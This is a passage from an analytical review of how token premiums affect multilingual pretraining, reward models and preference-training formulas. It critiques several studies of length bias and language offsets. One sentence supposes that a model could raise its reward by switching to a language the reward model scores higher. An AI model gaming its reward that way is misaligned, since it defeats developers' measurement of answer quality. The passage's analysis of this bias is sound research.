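They then looked for the cause. On parallel text, agglutinative languages took 3.5 percent more tokens, but token count was not significantly related to perplexity (p = 0.154). Misplaced token boundaries did not explain the gap either. The tokenizers split 66 percent of the tested agglutinative words at the boundary between stem and ending, compared with 53 percent of the fusional ones.

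The gap was smaller in a different set of models, called Goldfish, whose developers had adjusted the amount of training text in each language for its byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen conclude that agglutinative languages had done worse because their training text held less content.

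This would be good evidence for the budget argument if only the amount of text had changed. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, point out that the Goldfish models also had different tokenizers, larger vocabularies and a different selection of languages. Only three languages appear in all three of Arnett and Bergen's analyses. Perplexity was also still 8 percent higher for agglutinative languages, and missing the threshold for significance does not show that the gap is gone. (The paper's test statistic of 1.18 would in fact give a p-value of about 0.24, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.)

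Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity between languages, even on translations. A Spanish question about playing chess could be translated into English as "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". The shorter version might have a lower perplexity than the Spanish and the longer one a higher perplexity, so which model looks better would depend on the translator's choice.

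They suggest that agglutinative languages are harder partly because more tokens can plausibly come next. In parliamentary debates, their measure of this variety is 2.12 for English and 7.14 for Finnish. They have not yet tested whether this measure predicts how well models learn each language.

### Separating the budget from the fragments

A controlled test has to change the tokenizer while keeping the language and model design the same. Meister and colleagues did this with 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and found that the choice of tokenizer affected results in every language. The tokenizer measures associated with better predictions differed between languages, so low fertility is not a universal sign of quality. Using nine measures for each language, they correctly identified the better of two tokenizers 89 percent of the time. But their main comparison gave every model the same number of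 training tokens, so models whose tokenizers produced longer tokens were also trained on more text.

Earlier controlled studies also had conflicting results. According to the overview in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), fertility did not always predict performance, and a tokenizer designed to produce as few tokens as possible did not yield better models. Another study found that better compression went with better performance, especially in small models and in text generation.

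The design of *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) can separate the two effects. It compares a tokenizer that handles the vowel signs of Nepali's Devanagari script badly with a corrected version. Run A uses the faulty tokenizer, and run B uses the corrected one on the same number of tokens. Run C uses the faulty tokenizer on enough tokens to cover as much text as run B. The difference between A and C shows the effect of reading more text, and the difference between B and C shows the effect of the fragments themselves.

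The models in all three runs have 268 million parameters and train on both Nepali and English. The paper measures their prediction error per byte of text. Error per token would be misleading, because predicting a small fragment is easier than predicting a whole word.

The corrected tokenizer improved the English results by 1.84 percent over run A, even though it needed 2.1 percent more tokens per English word. The two languages shared one token budget, so using fewer tokens for Nepali left room for more text in both. Splitting words into many tokens in one language can therefore also reduce what a model learns in another.

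The same design would suit Amharic, where o200k needs 8.97 tokens per word and Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer needs 3.04:

| Run | Tokenizer | Amharic tokens | Amharic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | o200k | 900 million | 100 million |
| B | Gemma 4 | 900 million | 296 million |
| C | o200k | 2.66 billion | 296 million |

If run C matched run B, the damage in run A would come from too little text, and a developer could fix it with more training. If run B still did better, the damage would come from the fragments themselves. That result would be especially convincing because run C also gets about three times as much computation as run B.

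To settle the dispute over African languages, researchers would have to repeat the three runs with several random starting points and different amounts of text. They would also have to include a language such as Wolof, which has a low token premium and little text, and measure how well the finished models answer questions as well as their prediction error.

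## Reward models judging the same answers in 23 languages

After pretraining, developers train a language model further on people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score. The usual formula turns the difference between the scores, *r*, into the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1:

$$\Pr(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

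Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use such scores to filter training data and block unsafe answers. For some of this work they instead use a judge, an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers, often from 1 to 5.

Many reward models give longer answers higher scores. If those scores depend on length in tokens, an Amharic answer counts as several times longer than the same answer in English.

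### Length bias and its corrections

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the benefit of preference training comes from answer length. It used three datasets: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and synthetic conversations (RLCD). On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training. Among answers of similar length, 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

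They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after training with the reward model. On the other two datasets, the preference rate was one percentage point higher with the length formula than with the reward model.

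Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026). They paired wrong answers to school math problems with correct answers of about 170 words and with the same correct answers padded to about 480 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several recent ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, picked it less often.

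Penalizing length can also make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model while subtracting points for every token. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model expressed more confidence, and its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered accuracy. A model can shorten an answer by dropping its hedges, and reward models already tend to favor confident wording.

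Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for such biases and found that none came with enough evidence that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They also retested one length correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now gave longer answers lower scores. A correction fitted to many languages at once could similarly remove the average bias while leaving a bias within each language.

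### What a premium does to a biased score

All these experiments used English data, so the effect of a token premium has to be worked out. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of the answer's quality *q*, a constant offset *o* for the language, and *b* points per token. If the same content would take *m* tokens in English, it takes *Pm* tokens in a language with premium *P*, so

$$r = q + o + b\,P\,m$$

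When the reward model compares two answers to one prompt in the same language, the difference is

$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + b\,P\,(m_1 - m_2)$$

The offset cancels, but the premium multiplies the effect of the length difference. Suppose the bias adds half a point per 100 tokens, and two answers would take 200 and 300 tokens in English. If the shorter one is better by one point, it scores half a point higher in English. At a premium of 3, the answers take 600 and 900 tokens, so the longer one gains 1.5 points from its extra length and scores half a point higher than the shorter one.

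This happens only if the reward model responds to the number of tokens. A model that instead favors answers with more words, facts or bullet points would treat translations differently, and *P* might have no effect.

The offset matters when scores from different languages are used together. A safety filter with one threshold for all languages accepts more answers in a language with a high offset. A developer who keeps the best-scoring tenth of a multilingual collection gets too many answers in that language. If a model can choose its answer language, it can raise its score by switching to one with a higher offset.

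In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept each prompt in its original language and had reward models score translations of the answer into ten languages. The scores were much more consistent across languages for some models than for others, and some models gave English answers higher scores. In the weaker models, changing the language of an answer could affect the score more than changing the cultural facts in it.

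### Token counts in four training methods

Token counts also enter the formulas used to train the language model itself. For example, an English answer might have 200 tokens and an Amharic answer with the same content 600. This premium of 3 is modest for Amharic by Câmara's counts.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model. Its implied score for an answer is how much more probable the model in training makes it than a fixed reference model does, summed over the answer's tokens:

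$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}$$

Here π is the probability each model gives to token *t*, *n* is the number of tokens, and β is a constant. If training raises the logarithm of every token's probability by 0.01, the score rises by 2β for the English answer and 6β for the Amharic one. But the later fragments of a word are often almost certain once the first has appeared, so their probabilities can hardly rise. If the logarithm rises only a third as much for each fragment as for a whole word, the two scores rise by the same amount.

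*SimPO* (2024) uses an average instead. It drops the reference model and divides the answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}} = \frac{\beta}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t)$$

It also requires the preferred answer to score higher than the other by a fixed margin. Suppose two English answers have average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.5. With β at 2, their scores differ by 0.6, which exceeds a margin of 0.5. If the Amharic versions have the same total log-probabilities spread over three times as many tokens, the averages are −0.4 and −0.5. Their scores differ by only 0.2, so training adjusts the model more strongly on the Amharic pair.

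A token premium therefore changes DPO's sum when fragments behave like whole words, and SimPO's average when they don't.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a separate reward for each answer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers in the group are in the same language, subtracting the average cancels any constant offset in the rewards for that language.

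A per-token bias does not cancel. If quality and length are independent and each account for half the variance of English scores, then in a language with a token premium of 3, the length term's variance is nine times as large and length accounts for 90 percent of the total. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages at the same overall size, but quality has little influence on them.

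GRPO next averages the training signal over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers. With *G* answers of *n* tokens each and a signal *s* for each token, the objective is roughly

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} s_{i,t}$$

*DAPO* (2025) replaces this with one average over all tokens:

$$J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i n_i} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} s_{i,t}$$

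For a batch with only the English and the Amharic answer, the weights are:

| | Each English token | Each Amharic token | English answer | Amharic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/400 | 1/1,200 | 50% | 50% |
| DAPO | 1/800 | 1/800 | 25% | 75% |

Under DAPO, the Amharic answer has three times as much influence on the update, although its meaning is the same. As in pretraining, much of that extra influence may be wasted.

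DAPO's formula adds up only the answers to one prompt, so if these are all in the same language, no weight moves between languages. The 25 to 75 split appears when software takes the total over a batch of different prompts. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025), a report on a medical model, describes an implementation that divides by the number of tokens in the local batch.

Within one language, a constant premium does not change the ratios between GRPO's weights. A token in a 200-token answer weighs three times as much as one in a 600-token answer, and the ratio is still three if both answers double in length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this weighting makes the model favor shorter answers when it is correct, a bias that a constant premium would not make worse. The paper also found the same division by answer length in several open-source versions of PPO, an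 older training method.

It is also unclear which average produces longer answers. *DAPO* reports that GRPO's average lets answers grow because it penalizes bad patterns in long answers too weakly. But in the experiments in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), DAPO's token average consistently produced longer answers than GRPO.

### A length penalty set in tokens

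Lamparth and colleagues used a penalty that subtracts λ points per 100 tokens. At λ = 4, the English answer loses 8 points and the Amharic one 24. Much of that difference cancels when the model compares Amharic answers only with each other, but the incentive to shorten is still stronger in Amharic, because cutting a tenth of the content gains 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 in English.

For the same content, the penalty in Amharic is as strong as it would be in English at λ = 12. Lamparth and colleagues tested λ only up to 8, where the English model had already lost accuracy. A setting that seems mild in English could therefore cause an Amharic model to leave out facts or caveats.

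Fixed limits have a similar effect. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes how DAPO can gradually lower the reward once an answer passes a maximum length. If Amharic takes three times as many tokens as English, a limit of 3,000 tokens allows only as much Amharic text as would take 1,000 tokens in English. Such penalties can greatly shorten answers. Adly and colleagues saw the average answer fall from about 1,428 tokens to 245 before recovering to 465.

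Dividing the token count by the premium would make the penalty equal for equal content. Fitting a separate penalty to each language can also remove most of the distortion. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, though their aim was to keep an English-trained DPO model from simply selecting the longest answers when it scored answers in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French. For each language, they chose the penalty that minimized the difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers.

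In the first round of training, the penalty made answers 18 percent shorter on average. The model's win rate rose from 14.3 to 16.5 percent when adjusted for length, but fell from 23.1 to 21.9 percent without the adjustment. Yang and colleagues compared their penalty only with no penalty, so the result does not show whether separate penalties for each language work better than one shared by all languages.

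### Eight evaluators and 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) looked directly for language offsets, using scores from four judges and four reward models for the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. The prompts and answers come from RewardBench, an English test of reward models, and its multilingual version. They cover chat, a harder chat set with tempting wrong answers (Chat-Hard), reasoning and safety.

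All eight evaluators gave significantly different scores to different languages. The table shows average scores for nine of the languages. The reward models' scores are standardized.

| | Four judges (1 to 5) | Four reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Arabic | 3.39 | 0.22 |
| German | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Chinese | 3.33 | −0.38 |
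| Indonesian | 3.30 | −0.38 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |

Languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81. Indonesian was an exception, because it has less web text than the large European languages but scored near the bottom.

"Lower-resource" is relative here, since Hindi and Arabic are high-resource languages in the classification that Zhou and colleagues list. None of the 23 languages is as poorly supported as Amharic, Khmer or Wolof, so extending the pattern to those languages would be a guess.

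The offsets have large effects on filters. Zhou and colleagues set one threshold per reward model and category so that half of all answers passed, and the share that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. That figure seems to be an average over the four reward models in the Chat-Hard category, since Skywork-Llama alone had a 44-point gap in the safety category, where it accepted 23 percent of the English answers and 67 percent of the Ukrainian ones.

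One of those answers accepted the premise of the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, well above it. In both languages, the model still scored it lower than a better answer that challenged the premise.

The usual test doesn't detect this problem because it measures pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, and an offset cancels out in each comparison. Zhou and colleagues describe this accuracy as above 90 percent, but in their results only one of the eight evaluators averages above 90 percent across chat and safety. The other seven average between 80 and 89 percent. Accuracy also varies between languages. For example, Skywork-Llama ranks 99 percent of chat pairs correctly in English, 83 percent in Hindi and 74 percent in Hebrew.

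Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two other judges that they call frontier models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, with acceptance gaps of 14 to 33 points. Both are far behind the leading models of late 2026, which might behave differently.

The texts may also not be equivalent across languages. Zhou and colleagues say that professionals translated the multilingual version, while Zhang and colleagues say it relies on machine translation. If a translation obscures what is wrong with a bad answer, that answer could score higher even if the evaluator is unbiased.

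### One offset per language

The simplest correction is to estimate each language's offset and subtract it. Zhou and colleagues took the difference between a language's average score and the average over all languages:

$$r' = r - (\bar{r}_L - \bar{r}_{\text{all}})$$

This is the same as giving each language its own threshold. For the reward models, it reduced the average acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The reduction averaged 60.9 percent over the 16 combinations of model and category.

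They also report that the correction removed 100 percent of the variance between the languages' average scores. Subtracting the averages makes them equal by definition, whatever caused the differences, so this result doesn't confirm their claim that a single offset per language captures those differences. They tested the correction on the same scores they had used to estimate the offsets, so it would probably work somewhat less well on new answers.

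Some of the remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. English has the largest standard deviation, 5.92, compared with 4.69 for Persian. Even when two languages have the same average score, different shares of their answers can pass the same threshold if their spreads differ. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because each category has only 100 answers per language and the measure uses only the highest and lowest of 23 results.

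### Surprise or length?

Zhou and colleagues suspect that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty as negative log-likelihood (NLL), summed over all the tokens of an answer. NLL is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. On average across the reward models, languages with higher summed NLL received higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

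The summed NLL also grows with the number of tokens. Dividing it by the NLL per token gives an approximate token count. The figures below are for the base model of URM-Llama, one of the four reward models.

| | Summed NLL | NLL per token | Implied tokens | Tokens relative to English | Summed NLL relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
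| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns are almost the same. NLL per token hardly varies, so nearly all of the 2.6-fold difference in summed NLL comes from the number of tokens. For Hindi, Arabic and Italian, the implied token ratios are below the premiums Serval measured for Llama 3 on news, which is plausible because some of the answers contain code and math.

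Zhou and colleagues have a good reason to sum surprise over tokens instead of averaging it. Text in an unfamiliar language is harder for a model to predict, but the tokenizer also splits it into more pieces, so an average per token can hide the difference. On parallel text, the sum is the fairer measure of total surprise. However, it doesn't separate the effect of surprise on the score from the effect of length, because here the two rise together.

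The NLL values are suspicious. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3's 128,000 tokens would average 11.8 per token, or 17 in bits. A trained model should average far less, but these values are around 33. The calculation probably contains an error, and if that error gives every token about the same NLL, the sum is little more than a token count. Skywork-Gemma's summed NLL values are much lower, between 559 and 954, and their correlation with scores is weaker but still significant, at 0.51.

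Other measures of uncertainty do not use token probabilities. URM-Llama predicts five qualities of an answer separately, and its scores were higher in languages where these predictions disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.73. For two of the judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgments of each answer and measured how much their meanings differed. This measure's correlations with score were 0.68 and 0.65.

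These results make the uncertainty explanation more credible, since none of the measures is just another way of counting tokens. But they don't rule out length as a cause, because an evaluator may also become less consistent when it processes a longer sequence. The comparison of judgments also relies on a model to determine whether two texts mean the same thing, and that model may be less reliable in some languages than in others.

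### Testing the token explanation

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* does not control for token count or any other measure of length in its main analysis or appendices, so a bias toward more tokens could explain the offsets. Across eight languages, the correlation between Llama 3 premium and the average score from the two Llama-based reward models is 0.78, which is consistent with such a bias. The premiums are Serval's for the seven non-English languages in both his table and this study, and 1 for English. With so few languages, however, the correlation may instead reflect differences in script or in the amount of training text.

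The scores within each language are harder to reconcile with the idea that reward models favor answers with more tokens. Longer answers generally have higher summed negative log-likelihood (NLL), so a reward model with this preference should give higher scores to answers with higher NLL in the same language. The table shows the average slope within languages and the correlation between languages. The two are on different scales, so only their signs can be compared.

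| | Chat, within languages | Chat, between languages | Chat-Hard, within languages | Chat-Hard, between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Skywork-Gemma | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.88 | 0.63 |
| Skywork-Llama | −0.92 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.55 |
| URM-Llama | −1.38 | 0.12 | −1.33 | 0.50 |

Within a language, three of the four reward models gave lower scores to answers with higher negative log-likelihood (NLL), but across languages, they gave higher scores to languages with higher NLL. If the models simply scored answers higher for having more tokens, both relationships would be positive. For reasoning, Skywork-Gemma shows the reverse pattern, in which scores rise with NLL within each of the 23 languages but the correlation across languages is −0.66.

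The comparison is not decisive, because answers within a language differ in content as well as length. If the longest bad answers also contain the most mistakes, those mistakes could lower their scores enough to hide a preference for length. Even so, the same slopes are a problem for the uncertainty explanation, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that language still helped to predict scores after they accounted for NLL.

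Only BTRM-Qwen has, in both chat categories, the signs that a preference for tokens would produce. Comparing Hindi and Arabic provides another check, because tokenizers treat the two so differently. The premiums below are Serval's figures for Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which substitute for the older Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 that the reward models use.

| | Hindi premium | Arabic premium | Hindi score | Arabic score |
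|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | 4.56 | 1.66 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| URM-Llama | 2.63 | 1.73 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Skywork-Llama | 2.63 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Skywork-Gemma | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

Hindi takes almost three times as many tokens as Arabic on Qwen's tokenizer, yet BTRM-Qwen scores the two languages alike. Hindi has its clearest advantage on Skywork-Gemma, where it probably takes fewer tokens than Arabic. This pattern is close to the reverse of what one would expect from token counts. A comparison of two languages isn't conclusive, though, because the base models were also trained on different amounts of Hindi and Arabic.

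None of these studies shows length bias acting through token premiums. The formulas show how it could, but the scores give some reason to doubt that this effect explains most of the offsets. A direct test would add each answer's token count to the regression, along with its length in characters, and compare reward models with different tokenizers but the same training data.

### Weaker judgment as another explanation

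The score differences between languages may come from how accurately a reward model judges answers in each language, rather than from token counts or a general tendency to score some languages higher. Each RewardBench item has a good answer and a bad one, and Zhou and colleagues compared languages using only the bad ones. A reward model that is less accurate in Hindi than in English will miss more of the flaws in a bad Hindi answer and score it too high. It may miss the merits of good Hindi answers just as often and score those too low.

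The narrower spread of scores in Persian, Turkish and Hindi fits this explanation, as does the lower pairwise accuracy in Hindi and Hebrew. Comparing the scores of good answers across languages would test it. If good answers also score higher in Hindi than in English, the reward models give higher scores in Hindi regardless of quality.

If the good answers score lower instead, the offset correction could do harm. Zhou and colleagues estimated the offsets from bad answers, so the correction subtracts points from every Hindi answer. A filter would then block more of the bad Hindi answers, but also more of the good ones, whose scores were already too low.

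## The same questions answered in English and Norwegian

Reward models that treat languages differently may also cause language models to write differently in each language, and the easiest difference to measure is answer length. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 68 questions on ethics, culture, health and social life. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. Each model received every question in four combinations of question language and answer language. After the researchers excluded the questions that a model had refused in any combination, 337 answers remained for each combination.

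| Question → answer | Average words | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English → English | 428 | 614 |
| Norwegian → Norwegian | 345 | 804 |
| Norwegian → English | 268 | not reported |
| English → Norwegian | 204 | 460 |

When asked the same questions in Norwegian instead of English, the models write answers with 19 percent fewer words but 31 percent more tokens. The token counts come from cl100k_base, GPT-4's tokenizer.

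### Words, characters and tokens

Either unit could mislead. Compound words lower the Norwegian word counts, and the token premium raises the token counts. Parallel text gives a way to check. In *Towards Linguistically-Aware and Language-Independent Tokenization for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the same FLORES text takes 25,809 tokens in English and 40,382 in Norwegian on cl100k_base, a premium of 1.565. Dividing by it converts the Norwegian answers to English equivalents:

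$$\frac{804}{1.565} \approx 514 \qquad\qquad \frac{460}{1.565} \approx 294$$

The all-Norwegian answers thus hold about 16 percent less content than the all-English ones, close to what the word counts suggest.

The same correction applies to the shortest answers, which came when the question stayed in English but the answer had to be in Norwegian. These answers shrank by 52 percent in words (from 614 to 294), 54 percent in characters and only 25 percent in tokens. The token figure is misleading because it depends on the tokenizer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the 52 percent drop reflects the tokenizer, but a word count does not depend on one. Characters are also an almost neutral unit for this pair, since the Norwegian FLORES text has only 1.3 percent more of them than the English.

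The size of the reversal also depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. Silfverström put the Norwegian premium at about 1.35 on GPT-6.1. At that premium, the all-Norwegian answers would take 13 percent more tokens than the English ones instead of 31 percent.

### Answers that ran out of tokens

A tokenizer can still directly shorten an answer when output tokens are limited. The limit was 1,000 tokens for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Phi-4 and 2,000 for Claude, while Gemini kept its default. At the averages above, 1,000 tokens are about 700 words in English but only 430 in Norwegian.

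Nguyen and colleagues did not record why each answer stopped, so they looked for answers without final punctuation. They found 58 among the all-Norwegian answers and 14 among the all-English ones. The three models with the 1,000-token limit produced 46 of the Norwegian cases (about 23 percent of their Norwegian answers) and 9 of the English ones (about 4 percent). Claude produced 11 of the Norwegian cases, but its English answers averaged 171 words, far below its limit. Some of those 11 may have ended on a list item without a full stop.

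The limit probably does not explain the whole difference in words. For the all-Norwegian average to match the English one, the 58 unfinished answers would have needed about 480 more words each, which would roughly double the length of most of them. The limit explains even less of why Norwegian answers to English questions were short. Those answers averaged 460 tokens, and only 18 were unfinished.

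### An instruction in only half of the prompts

When the question and answer were in the same language, the prompt contained only the question. When the languages differed, the prompt began with an instruction, either "answer in Norwegian:" before an English question or the Norwegian for "answer in English:" before a Norwegian question. Answers were shortest on average in the two combinations with this instruction.

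Across prompts with and without the instruction, answers to English questions averaged 316 words and answers to Norwegian ones 306, so the language of the question made little difference by itself. Across both languages, answers averaged 386 words without the instruction and 236 with it, which is 39 percent fewer.

Nguyen and colleagues present their main result as an interaction, meaning that the effect of the answer language depends on the question language. They estimate it at about 300 words. In a design with four combinations, the interaction is

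$$(428 + 345) - (204 + 268) = 301$$

The first bracket contains the prompts without an instruction, and the second contains the prompts with one. The interaction and the effect of the instruction are therefore the same number, and the data cannot separate them. Models may write less when they have to switch languages, or an instruction before the question may make the task look narrower. Adding "answer in English:" to the English questions, and the equivalent instruction to the Norwegian ones, would have made it possible to distinguish these explanations.

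### Four suggested causes

Nguyen and colleagues suggest four causes for the differences in length: the tokenizer, training on mostly English preferences, a shortage of Norwegian text and safety hedging. Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions were 69 percent longer than Norwegian answers to English questions. The first three causes cannot explain this gap alone, because they were the same for both sets of answers.

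Output limits, preference training or scarce data could still explain a smaller difference. Across both question languages, English answers averaged 348 words and Norwegian answers 274, or 21 percent fewer. Each average includes one combination with the instruction, so the instruction's effect cancels if it is equally strong in both. The experiment cannot show which of the three causes, if any, produced the remaining difference.

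To examine the role of preference training, the paper compares models. Most preference data is in English, so if length bias is the cause, models with more of this training should write especially long English answers. The comparison uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| | English → English, words | English → Norwegian, words | Reduction | Cohen's *d* |
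|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 543 | 157 | 71% | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 441 | 175 | 60% | 3.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 661 | 346 | 48% | 2.18 |
| Phi-4 | 324 | 214 | 34% | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 171 | 126 | 26% | 1.52 |

The ordering of the models gives little support to this explanation. Phi-4, which the paper describes as having less preference training, has the smallest *d*, but its answers vary a lot in length, which lowers *d*. Measured in words, Claude has the smallest reduction, and Anthropic surely trained it heavily on preferences too.

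Safety hedging is the explanation with the least evidence. All 26 refusals were to Norwegian questions, but the length comparison leaves those questions out. Twenty of the 26 concern the same two requests to translate a medical text into Norwegian, which failed on all five models. That looks more like a fault in the data collection than five safety filters blocking the same requests. Hedging would also tend to lengthen an answer by adding caveats.

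The paper also reports that the four versions of an answer are similar in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.83 between their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. This measure mostly captures the topic, so it can miss differences that matter to a reader. For example, when asked in English about infant formula, Claude recommended American brands such as Similac and Enfamil, but when told to answer in Norwegian, it recommended brands sold in Norway.

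### Claude in six languages

In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) avoided the instruction problem by letting the model answer in the language of the question. She gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six languages and ran each three times.

| | Average words | Answers with lists, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 266 | 27 |
| Spanish | 240 | 26 |
| Italian | 239 | 26 |
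| Romanian | 220 | 23 |
| English | 213 | 26 |
| German | 205 | 23 |

French answers had 30 percent more words than German ones, partly because the two languages use different numbers of words for the same content. French needs about 15 percent more words than English, by the estimate from Petrov's and Somide's counts, so the French answers are equivalent to about 232 English words. With this adjustment, they are 9 percent longer than the English answers, down from 25 percent. German writes compounds as single words, which lowers its word count.

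With only twelve prompts, the results could also owe much to chance, and Baluta gives no standard deviations. The difference in list use is only four answers. One prompt was deliberately vague: "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" In German, Claude asked for more information in all three runs, while in French it went on to give advice. If the French answers to that prompt were 240 words longer, that prompt alone would account for a third of the gap in average length. Baluta does report that the pattern held across prompts.

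The token premium is unlikely to explain the difference between French and German, because the two languages have similar premiums on all six tokenizers for which Serval measured both. English answers, which carry no premium, are also almost as short as the German ones. Serval did not measure German on Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 probably has an older tokenizer than the one he tested, since *M-GATE* (2026) reports that the tokenizer changed with Claude 4.7. French and German premiums could differ on Sonnet 4.6's tokenizer alone, but there is no evidence that they do.

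### Reasoning length under fixed limits

Reasoning models often write far more while working on a problem than in the answer. In *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) gave 25 school exam questions in 43 languages to Claude and GPT models at fixed effort settings. Across languages, the correlation between the number of tokens in the questions and in the output was 0.95 for Claude and 0.33 for GPT. The tokenizer could account for most of the differences in Claude's output length, but not in GPT's. GPT's reasoning is hidden, but if much of it is in English whatever the question's language, we would expect a weak correlation.

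*Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compared the length of reasoning in German, Thai and Swahili with reasoning in English on the same school math problems. Dividing the token ratio by the premium gives a rough measure of how much content a model writes in each language. The Norwegian row is from the all-Norwegian answers above, and Claude's premium is the ratio of question tokens.

| | Tokens relative to English | Premium | Content relative to English |
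|---|---|---|---|
| German, Qwen3-8B | 1.47 | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Norwegian, five models | 1.31 | 1.57 | 0.84 |
| Thai, Qwen3-8B | 2.04 | 2.55 | 0.80 |
| Thai, Claude | 2.01 | 2.71 | 0.74 |
| Swahili, Qwen3-8B | 1.18 | 1.94 | 0.61 |

In every case except Claude's French answers, the model uses more tokens than in English but seems to write less. The ratios have other possible explanations. Claude sometimes switched languages while reasoning, for example from Kazakh to Russian, and text in a language with a lower premium would make the ratio too low. Qwen got many more Swahili problems wrong, so its Swahili reasoning may be short because it is incomplete.

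Counting tokens instead of words can also make a saving disappear. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several open models to reason in Greek instead of mostly English. Nvidia's NemotronH then used a third fewer words but about as many tokens as before. OpenAI's gpt-oss used slightly more words and 1.6 times as many tokens. Only Qwen used substantially fewer of both. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that the same token limit is about 2.4 times tighter in Greek than in English.

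Goyal and Ray measured how such limits affect accuracy. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers at a given limit and again at that limit multiplied by the language's premium. The table gives the limit at which the two scores differed most.

| | Limit in tokens | Correct | Limit × premium | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 192 | 16.1% | 299 | 50.3% |
| Thai | 256 | 6.2% | 652 | 45.1% |
| Swahili | 128 | 8.7% | 247 | 23.7% |

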